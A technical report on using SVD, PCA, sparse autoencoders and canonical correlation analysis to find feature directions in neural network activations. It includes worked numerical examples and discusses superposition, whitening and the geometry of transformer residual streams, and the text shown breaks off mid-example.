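# Finding orthogonal feature directions in neural networks with SVD, PCA and SVCCA, and matching them across layers

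## Activations, directions and the two matrix decompositions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) are closely related linear algebra methods for finding the main axes of a table of numbers. Researchers apply them to the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output, hoping that some of the axes stand for something a person could name, such as the tone of a sentence or the colour of an object. A third method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), builds on SVD to find axes that two layers or two networks have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions that Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to trace how the hidden states of a simple recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

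A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. A layer with d neurons therefore turns an input into a vector of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Stacking the vectors for n inputs as rows gives the n × d activation matrix X, which has one column per neuron. For a language model, each row usually corresponds to a token, which is a word or piece of a word.

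It is often hard to tell what each neuron responds to by reading X column by column, because a single neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look at directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v in activation space, with d weights whose squares add up to one. An example's score on v is the dot product of its activation with v, and Xv gives the scores for the whole dataset. A single neuron is the special case with one weight at 1 and the others at 0.

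A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The rest of this report relies on the working assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction, so that the score measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and cite counterexamples in which a feature spreads over several interacting subspaces.

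### From variance to directions

PCA finds the directions along which the examples vary most. It first mean-centres the data by subtracting each column's average from that column, which puts the mean of the points at the origin. With X centred, the covariance matrix is C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Its diagonal entries are the variances of the neurons. Its off-diagonal entries are the covariances of each pair of neurons, which are positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the scores on any direction v is vᵀCv.

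PCA finds the direction with the largest variance by maximising vᵀCv while holding the length of v at one, since stretching v would otherwise increase the variance without limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives Cv = λv, so v must be an eigenvector of C, a vector that C only scales, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal direction. PCA then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found, which gives the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the full derivation. It uses "component" only for the column of scores, while other authors also use it for the direction.

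SVD reaches the same directions without forming C. Any matrix at all factors as

X = U S Vᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the singular values, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per example. Multiplying both sides by V gives XV = US. So column i of U holds the examples' scores on direction vᵢ, scaled to unit length, and sᵢ is the scale. One can also write X as a sum of layers, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and in each layer every example is some multiple of one direction.

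The link to PCA takes one line. Because UᵀU is the identity matrix, XᵀX = V S² Vᵀ. If X is centred, the columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of C, and the variance along vᵢ is sᵢ² / (n − 1). PCA is the SVD of the centred activation matrix. The variance explained by a direction is its share of the total:

sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The leading principal directions also give the best compressed copy of the data. Suppose we keep only k directions and replace each example with the nearest point in the subspace they span. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each example splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The total is fixed, so losing the least is the same as keeping the most. Let wᵢ be the squared length of the projection of principal direction vᵢ onto the subspace. The total squared length kept is then w₁s₁² + w₂s₂² + …. Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they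 add up to k, so this sum is largest when wᵢ is 1 for the k largest singular values and 0 for the rest. This happens when the subspace is spanned by the first k principal directions.

This is the Eckart–Young theorem, which *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states for two measures of error. The sum of squared differences over all entries equals the sum of the discarded sᵢ². The most that the error matrix can stretch any unit vector is the first discarded singular value, sₖ₊₁.

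Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the solutions are nested, meaning the best subspace of k + 1 dimensions contains the best one of k, so directions can be found one at a time. People sometimes rotate the first k directions among themselves to make them easier to interpret, but the rotated directions may no longer be nested, and the whole set can change when k increases by one.

### A worked example

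Take a layer with two neurons and five examples. Both columns already average zero.

| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Score on (1, −1)/√2 | Best copy with one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | (2, 2) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 | (2, 2) |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 | (−2, −2) |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −2.83 | 1.41 | (−2, −2) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

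The squares in each neuron's column add up to 20 and the products of the two columns to 12. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives

```
C = | 5  3 |
    | 3  5 |
```

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 9 = 0, so λ is 8 or 2. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which confirms that the directions are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 8, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 2. The first direction explains 8/10, or 80%, of the variance, whereas either neuron alone explains 50%. The squared singular values are 32 and 8, and the total squared distance between the last column of the table and the original data equals the smaller of these, 8.

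Centring can change the order of the directions. If we add 10 to neuron 1 and −10 to neuron 2 in every example, the covariance matrix stays the same, since the examples differ from one another just as before. But an SVD of the uncentred table now returns the same two directions in the opposite order. The direction (1, −1)/√2 comes first, with 97% of the sum of squares, because the average lies along it. This is consistent with Jolliffe and Cadima, who report from their own earlier work that centred and uncentred PCA often share many of their directions. They also complain that some fields use the name SVD only for the uncentred version, so it helps to check which version a paper means.

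The directions also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. Multiplying neuron 1's activations by ten moves the first direction to within four degrees of that neuron's axis, where it explains over 99% of the variance, even though the relation between the neurons is the same in all but units. Dividing each column by its standard deviation first removes this effect, but also gives a nearly silent neuron the same weight as a highly active one.

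### What the data leave open

The sign of a direction is arbitrary. If v solves Cv = λv, then so does −v, and flipping the signs of vᵢ and uᵢ together leaves X unchanged. Two software packages may return opposite signs for the same data, so referring to the "positive end" of a direction requires a sign convention.

Ties between singular values create a much larger ambiguity. If C had 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, every direction in the plane would have variance 5, and any perpendicular pair would serve as principal directions. Near-ties are almost as bad in practice. If the two off-diagonal entries were 0.01 instead of 0, the principal directions would be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the 0.01 were added to the first diagonal entry instead, they would be the neuron axes, 45 degrees away. A slightly different sample of text could easily change C by that much. When neighbouring singular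 values are close, only the subspace spanned by the corresponding directions is worth interpreting.

### Two meanings of orthogonal

The word "orthogonal" has two uses in this literature. It can mean that two directions are at right angles in activation space, so their dot product is zero. It can also mean that two sets of scores are uncorrelated over the data. Correlation depends on the examples as well as the directions, so either property can hold without the other.

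In the worked example, the two neuron axes are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 3/5. Conversely, the directions (1, 0) and (3, −5)/√34 are about 59 degrees apart, but their scores are uncorrelated over the five examples.

Principal directions are perpendicular by construction. Their scores are also uncorrelated, because the covariance of the scores on vⱼ and vₖ is vⱼᵀCvₖ = λₖvⱼᵀvₖ, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. When the variances are all different, no other full set of directions has both properties, apart from changes of sign. Canonical correlation analysis, which is used to find directions that two layers share, also gives uncorrelated scores, but its directions are generally not perpendicular.

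The network's own features need not be orthogonal. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Barez and colleagues list PCA's orthogonality requirement as a weakness because real features tend to correlate or overlap. They add that variance alone misses much information that matters only in some contexts.

### The residual stream

Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token a transformer carries along a running vector h, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

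h_next = h + F(h)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. A standard layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, in which several units called heads move information between tokens, so F also depends on the vectors of other tokens. The second comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. At any depth, h is the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus everything the layers so far have added. Both papers leave layer normalisation, a rescaling step, out of these formulas because most of it folds into the neighbouring weights.

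Every layer adds to the same vector, so activations at layer 3 and layer 20 are in the same space. This makes it meaningful to compare a direction from one layer with a direction from the other by taking their dot product, though a nonzero dot product does not prove that the two directions mean the same thing. Layers in a network without residual connections do not share coordinates in this way.

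The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Inside an MLP, the neuron axes are special because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, researchers need another way to choose axes, and PCA is one that takes little compute.

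The number of directions needed to explain most of the variance depends heavily on the model and on where in it the activations are measured. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports PCA on the residual streams of small transformers trained on a simple random process. The first three directions explained over 90% of the variance in six of eight measurements and about 89% in the other two.

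Activations in large language models are less compact. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million centred activation vectors at each of several places in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and measured their effective rank. Effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It equals the full dimension if all the singular values are equal and is close to 1 if one dominates. The effective rank was about 60% of the full dimension for the attention outputs and about 90% for the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

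Wang and colleagues then tested whether the small directions matter to the model. They set the activations to zero, added the directions back in order of size, and measured how much of the model's prediction loss was recovered. Recovering over 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. Ten principal directions of a large model's residual stream therefore capture only a small part of what the model uses, however much variance they explain.

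*ReasonCACHE* (2026) instead defines effective dimension as the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values reach 90% of the total, and finds that most attention heads in the final layer use fewer than half of their available dimensions by this count. (Squared singular values are variances only if the matrix is centred.) *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 90% count, together with the top two directions' share of the total, to measure how interpretable a classifier is. That seems a stretch, because concentrated variance makes a layer easier to plot but doesn't show what the leading directions stand for.

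### What the data did and what the layer can do

SVD also applies to a layer's weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx, but the factors have a different meaning than they do for a table of activations. If W = U S Vᵀ, an input equal to vᵢ produces the output sᵢuᵢ. The right singular vectors are therefore input directions, the left singular vectors are the corresponding output directions, and each singular value is the gain between them.

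This calculation uses no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The paper writes activations as row vectors, so the left singular vectors are a head's input directions.

SVD of a layer's weights and PCA of its inputs can rank the same directions differently. For example, suppose a layer has a gain of 3 along (1, −1)/√2 and a gain of 1 along (1, 1)/√2, and its inputs are the five examples above. SVD ranks (1, −1)/√2 first because it has the larger gain, while PCA ranks it last because the inputs vary least along it. In the output, the variance from (1, −1)/√2 is 3² × 2 = 18 and the variance from (1, 1)/√2 is 1² × 8 = 8, so the order matches the SVD ranking. If the gain along (1, −1)/√2 were 1.5 instead of 3, its output variance would be only 4.5, and the order would match the PCA ranking.

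Wang and colleagues split the variance of attention outputs in the same way. The variance along an output direction e is the squared length of Wᵀe, which comes from the weights, times the variance of the inputs along Wᵀe, which comes from the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, they attribute much of the outputs' low effective rank to the weights, which compress the heads' combined output into fewer dimensions.

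Sanyal and colleagues base a ranking on the same point. They take the matrix that determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another, compute its SVD, and multiply each singular value by the geometric mean of the variances of real tokens along its two directions. The variances matter because a direction on which all tokens have the same score adds the same constant to every attention score, however large its singular value, and the softmax, which turns those scores into proportions, cancels that constant.

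They then cut the low-ranking directions out of whole layers. In Llama-2-7B, doing this to four layers ranked as redundant raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58, while doing it to four others raised it to 8.11. This comparison is only between layers, so it does not show how much of the success is due to the variances and how much to the singular values.

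## Overlapping features in toy networks: what right angles gain and lose

PCA always returns perpendicular directions, even when a network's features are not. This constraint is useful because it simplifies nearly every calculation with directions.

Let v₁, …, v_d be perpendicular unit vectors, as many as the layer has dimensions. Any activation h is then the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its score:

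h = (v₁·h)v₁ + (v₂·h)v₂ + … + (v_d·h)v_d

Each score is a single dot product that doesn't depend on the other directions. By Pythagoras, the squared length of h is the sum of the squared scores. Averaging over centred data then shows that the variances along the directions add up to the total variance. No variance is counted twice, so it makes sense to say, for example, that ten directions together explain 60% of the total.

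Right angles also make ablation easier to interpret. Ablating v replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which lowers the score on another direction u by (u·v)(v·h). This difference is zero if u and v are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.6, ablating v also changes the score on u, so a change in the network's output could come from either direction.

### Two features that overlap

Now take a layer with two neurons and two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. An input that has the features with strengths a and b produces the activation h = af₁ + bf₂. If a and b are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix is

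```
C = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ = | 1.36  0.48 |
                    | 0.48  0.64 |
```

The eigenvalues add up to 2 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 0.64 (the determinant), so they are 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference of the features, (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894). Each feature has a cosine of 0.894 with the first eigenvector, an angle of about 27 degrees.

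An example's score on the first direction is 0.894(a + b), and its score on the second is 0.447(a − b). These scores are uncorrelated, but each combines both features. If f₁ represented French text and f₂ formal text, the examples with the highest scores on the first direction would be formal French, and a researcher might mistake formal French for a single feature.

More data would not help, because two perpendicular features along the principal directions, with variances 1.6 and 0.4, would give exactly the same covariance matrix C. Nothing computed from C alone can tell the two cases apart.

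When one feature dominates, PCA gets closer to that feature and further from the other. If a has variance 4 instead of 1, the first principal direction is only 7 degrees from f₁. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 44 degrees from f₂.

Even when the true directions are known, the dot product of h with f₁ is a + 0.6b, which includes some of the second feature. The variances along f₁ and f₂ are 1.36 each, so they add up to 2.72, even though the total variance is 2. Isolating a requires taking the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to f₂ and has a dot product of 1 with f₁.

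Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this second kind of vector a probe and draw the same arrangement for a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. They show that features can overlap heavily as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. In the example, this makes the reading noisier because the probe has length 1.25. Random noise in the activation contributes 56% more variance than it would with a probe of length one.

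### Superposition

Two features can be perpendicular in two dimensions, but when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent the extra features this way instead of dropping them.

They generated inputs x in which each entry is one feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, so column Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. It then tries to rebuild the input as

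x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset, or bias. The training loss is the squared error, in which each feature i has its own weight Iᵢ, its importance.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three, much as PCA would. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

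This doesn't happen without the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second is interference, the error that one feature causes when the network reads another. It rises with any overlap, positive or negative. A linear network never gains enough from storing more features than it has dimensions to make up for the added interference.

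When only one feature is active, negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU replaces the resulting negative output with zero. Opposite directions therefore cause errors only when both features are active at once. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative outputs this produces, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones. Sparsity makes it rare for features to be active together. At 90% sparsity, at most one of the five features is active in 92% of inputs, compared with 74% at 80% sparsity.

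PCA cannot recover a regular pentagon. Put five uncorrelated features with equal variance σ² at angles θ of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Then

```
C = σ² × | Σ cos²θ       Σ cosθ sinθ |  =  | 2.5σ²  0     |
         | Σ cosθ sinθ   Σ sin²θ     |     | 0      2.5σ² |
```

This is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all directions have the same eigenvalue and PCA cannot single out one pair of orthogonal directions. The same is true of features arranged in an equilateral triangle or any other regular polygon.

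Elhage and colleagues also define the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets as |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to unit length. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the values still clustered at fractions like these, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neatness is peculiar to the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found in toy experiments that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, changes the degree of superposition.

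Correlation between features makes PCA more useful. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a network represented two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features within each set always occurred together. In the trained network, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to each other, while the two sets overlapped. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA might be reasonable on data where only one such set is active.

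If the network has room for only one of two correlated features, it stores their normalised sum. PCA finds the same direction, even though that direction blends two properties of the input.

### How many directions fit

Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, because perpendicular vectors are linearly independent. Allowing angles close to 90° makes room for many more. The cosine between two random unit vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d = 4,096. The chance that the cosine's absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Since N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, all their cosines can stay within ε of zero as long as N is less than e^(dε²/4).

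For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that gives about 28,000 directions, with every pair within 6 degrees of perpendicular. For ε = 0.2, which allows 12 degrees, it gives more than 10¹⁷.

Small overlaps add up when several features are active together. If k features are active at full strength, the total error in any one score stays below ε as long as every cosine is below ε/k. Garg and colleagues use this to show that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one with a dot product, and they prove that nearly as many are necessary. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. With either method, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but dot products require the features to be much sparser.

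### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover overlapping directions like these from a network's activations. It is a small network that encodes each activation h as a longer list of non-negative numbers z and then rebuilds it:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D, c and b to minimise |h − ĥ|² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …). The second term, weighted by α, is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. The columns of D are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. There are usually more than d of them, and the method uses the penalty rather than requiring them to be perpendicular.

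*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that without the penalty, one could mix the columns of D with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in z, leaving ĥ unchanged. A penalty on each entry of z rules out every such mixing except reordering the entries and flipping their signs. In PCA, right angles and the ranking by variance serve the same purpose.

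The two-feature example shows when the penalty favours the true features. The table compares the total size of the coefficients needed to describe an activation, first using f₁ and f₂ and then using the two principal directions.

| Active features | Strengths on f₁, f₂ | Total size | Scores on principal directions | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.894, 0.447 | 1.34 |
| f₂ only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.894, −0.447 | 1.34 |
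| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.789, 0 | 1.79 |

The true features give a lower sparsity penalty when they occur separately, while the principal directions give a lower one when they occur together. In this example, the principal directions have the lower average penalty once both features are active in more than about 62% of the inputs that have either. A larger dictionary could also keep f₁ and f₂ and add their normalised sum as a third entry, since that gives the lowest penalty for an input with both. A sparse autoencoder can therefore also represent a combination of features as if it were a single feature.

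*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a condition under which the right dictionary can be distinguished from its rivals. It assumes that every activation combines at most K dictionary directions and that the data cover every combination of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, any rival dictionary that describes the activations perfectly and is efficient in both size and description length must use at least 2K directions for some input. Real text may not be varied enough to meet the second assumption, since some features rarely or never occur without each other.

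### Which inner product defines a right angle

The angle between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, and the network's function does not always single one out. Suppose we multiply every activation in the example by

```
A = | 1  −0.75 |
    | 0   1.25 |
```

and put A⁻¹ in front of the next layer's weights. The network computes the same outputs as before, but the features are now at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. PCA still can't find them, because the new covariance matrix is the identity and all directions tie.

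Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make this argument about the last step of a language model. The probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every probability the same but generally changes the angles between the γ vectors.

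"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing the inner product based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. For example, language (English or French) and gender (male or female) are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product is causal if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

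To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that the values of two separable concepts are unrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the variance is the same in every direction. The matrix A above does this in the two-feature example.

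Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2-7B were nearly perpendicular. Each concept's direction came from the average difference between paired words, such as "actor" and "actress". The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and languages. The ordinary inner product gave similar but less clean results in LLaMA-2-7B. In Gemma-2B, it did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked.

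A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that whitening produces this pattern almost by default. In its experiments, which use code from a follow-up paper on concept hierarchies, categories of random, unrelated words gave the same right angles, and so did an untrained, random unembedding. Words for joy came out perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. In Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space, random directions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines of only about 0.02.

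I find no independent support in the steering experiment either.

Park and colleagues found that adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king". But the size of the second effect is the causal inner product between the added concept and the difference between the two words, so the experiment measures the same near-perpendicularity again. The groups of related concepts are better evidence, since random directions would not form groups, but some of the overlap comes from shared words such as "adding", which appears in several verb concepts.

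Near-right angles generally need this kind of baseline. Guda reports that, in the residual streams of a range of language models, the unembedding direction of the predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance. Random directions in spaces of that size are usually within two degrees of 90, so its direction is, if anything, more aligned with those axes than a random one would be.

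### Normalisation and training

Park and colleagues' argument about changing the angles covers only the final dot product. Earlier layers normalise the residual stream before they read it, often with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm commutes with rotations, so rotating the whole residual stream preserves the network's function exactly. Stretching the space unevenly generally changes the function, because it changes the relative lengths of vectors. Rotations preserve angles, so right angles in such a residual stream are less arbitrary than Park and colleagues' argument might suggest.

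LayerNorm, another common method, also subtracts the mean of the entries and scales each coordinate separately. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that this breaks even the rotational symmetry.

The freedom is much greater inside an attention head, which compares tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Yao and colleagues observe that in standard attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every query-key dot product unchanged. The angles between keys and the results of PCA on the keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of weights, but the number of dimensions the keys span and the canonical correlations computed from them do not.

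The choice of axes can also affect training. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the step for each weight by that weight's gradient history, so its results depend on the coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that in a small matrix-fitting task with fixed data and a fixed starting point, rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same result up to rounding error. In a larger test, *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that GPT-2 with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse when a random rotation mixed its parameters.

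This shows that training affects the geometry, but not that it makes independent features perpendicular. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

### Independent factors in perpendicular subspaces

Some evidence suggests that networks do put independent things at right angles. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five parallel hidden random processes, or factors. At each step, three of the factors emit one of three symbols and the other two emit one of four. Each combination of symbols is a single token, and the token's number doesn't show that it has five parts. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a start marker.

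To predict the next token, the transformer has to track the probabilities of each factor's three hidden states, given the text so far. These probabilities sum to 1, so each factor takes two dimensions. Tracking the five factors separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. When the factors are independent, the 10-dimensional representation loses no information.

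The main transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. About 100 principal directions accounted for 95% of the variance before training, and 11 did after training. The separate representation would take up 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. The full joint representation could not have fit in 120 dimensions, but transformers with 480 dimensions, which had room for it, gave similar results.

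Factors can occupy few dimensions without being perpendicular to one another, so Shai and colleagues tested for this separately. They varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the centred activations. They did this for each factor, then ran PCA on all the data together. If the five subspaces were exactly perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of the full data. They added up to 14, and the full data had 12, so the subspaces were close to perpendicular but overlapped a little.

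The transformers also favoured this arrangement when it made predictions worse. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues gave each token some chance of being replaced by a random one. Because a reader of the sequence can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five factors become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

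The right angles here are between subspaces. Within a factor's two dimensions, directions that aren't perpendicular also carry information, because contexts that lead to similar predictions lie close together. Shai and colleagues see this as evidence against an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all concepts would be perpendicular if the network had enough dimensions.

Without further information, PCA on all the activations at once can mix two factors that have similar variances, even when their subspaces are exactly perpendicular. Shai and colleagues could separate the factors because they had built the data and could vary one factor at a time.

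These results are compatible with superposition. The five factors are always active and need only ten of the 120 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues' networks also gave dense features perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. A large language model probably has far more features than dimensions, and many of them are rare, so overlap is more likely there. Shai and colleagues expect large models to separate independent factors too, because this would save even more dimensions, but their experiments cover only small networks and synthetic data.

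## SVCCA on image classifiers: directions shared by two networks

PCA and sparse autoencoders find directions within a single network, so they can't show whether a direction reflects the task or an accident of one training run. We can check this by training a second network on the same data from a different random start and finding which directions the two share. But the networks don't share coordinates. Neuron 17 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in the other, and the layers may differ in size, so we can't compare their directions with a dot product.

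*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing responses instead of weights. When both networks process the same n images, each neuron produces n numbers, which form its column of the activation matrix X. Columns from different networks can be compared directly because they all have length n and entry i is always the response to image i.

In this view, a neuron is a vector in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per image. A layer is the subspace its neurons span, which contains every list of responses that a weighted sum of those neurons can produce. The scores Xv on a direction v are one such list. Two layers have something in common if their subspaces contain nearly parallel vectors, even if their individual neurons differ.

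### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in each of two such subspaces that is closest to the other subspace. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces CCA to the statistician Harold Hotelling, who in 1936 wanted to know what reading and arithmetic ability have in common. He had two reading scores and two arithmetic scores for each schoolchild, and looked for the weighted sum of the reading scores and the weighted sum of the arithmetic scores that correlated most strongly with each other.

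Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two layers over the same n examples. Write C_XX and C_YY for their covariance matrices and C_XY = XᵀY / (n − 1) for the cross-covariance, whose entries are the covariances between neurons of the first layer and neurons of the second. With weights a on the first layer and b on the second, the correlation between the scores Xa and Yb is

ρ = aᵀC_XY b / √(aᵀC_XX a × bᵀC_YY b)

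The numerator is the covariance of the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Scaling a or b by a positive factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by that factor, so the correlation depends only on the directions of a and b.

The covariance matrices in the denominator make this awkward to maximise, and whitening removes them. Let C_XX^(−1/2) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as C_XX and with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/√λ. Substituting a = C_XX^(−1/2) u and b = C_YY^(−1/2) v turns aᵀC_XX a into uᵀu and bᵀC_YY b into vᵀv, which leaves

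ρ = uᵀMv / (|u| |v|), where M = C_XX^(−1/2) C_XY C_YY^(−1/2)

For unit vectors u and v, uᵀMv is largest when they are the first left and right singular vectors of M, and the maximum is the first singular value. An SVD of M therefore gives all the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, which are its singular values. They lie between 0 and 1, and there are as many as the smaller layer has neurons. Undoing the substitution turns the i-th singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ into weights on the original neurons, aᵢ = C_XX^(−1/2) uᵢ and bᵢ = C_YY^(−1/2) vᵢ.

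The scores of different pairs are uncorrelated, because aᵢᵀC_XX aⱼ = uᵢᵀuⱼ = 0. The same holds across the two layers, where aᵢᵀC_XY bⱼ = uᵢᵀMvⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ. The angle between two directions in one layer is another matter. Their dot product is

aᵢᵀaⱼ = uᵢᵀ C_XX⁻¹ uⱼ

and this is usually not zero, since C_XX⁻¹ stretches some directions more than others. Raghu and colleagues call the directions orthogonal, but they mean the lists of scores. The derivation in Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, makes this clear. Unlike PCA, CCA doesn't look for its next direction in the remaining subspace. It only requires that the new scores be uncorrelated with the earlier scores.

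### Two small layers

The first network is the two-neuron layer from the first worked example. The second also has two neurons and receives the same five examples.

| Example | Network 1, neuron 1 | Network 1, neuron 2 | Network 2, neuron 1 | Network 2, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

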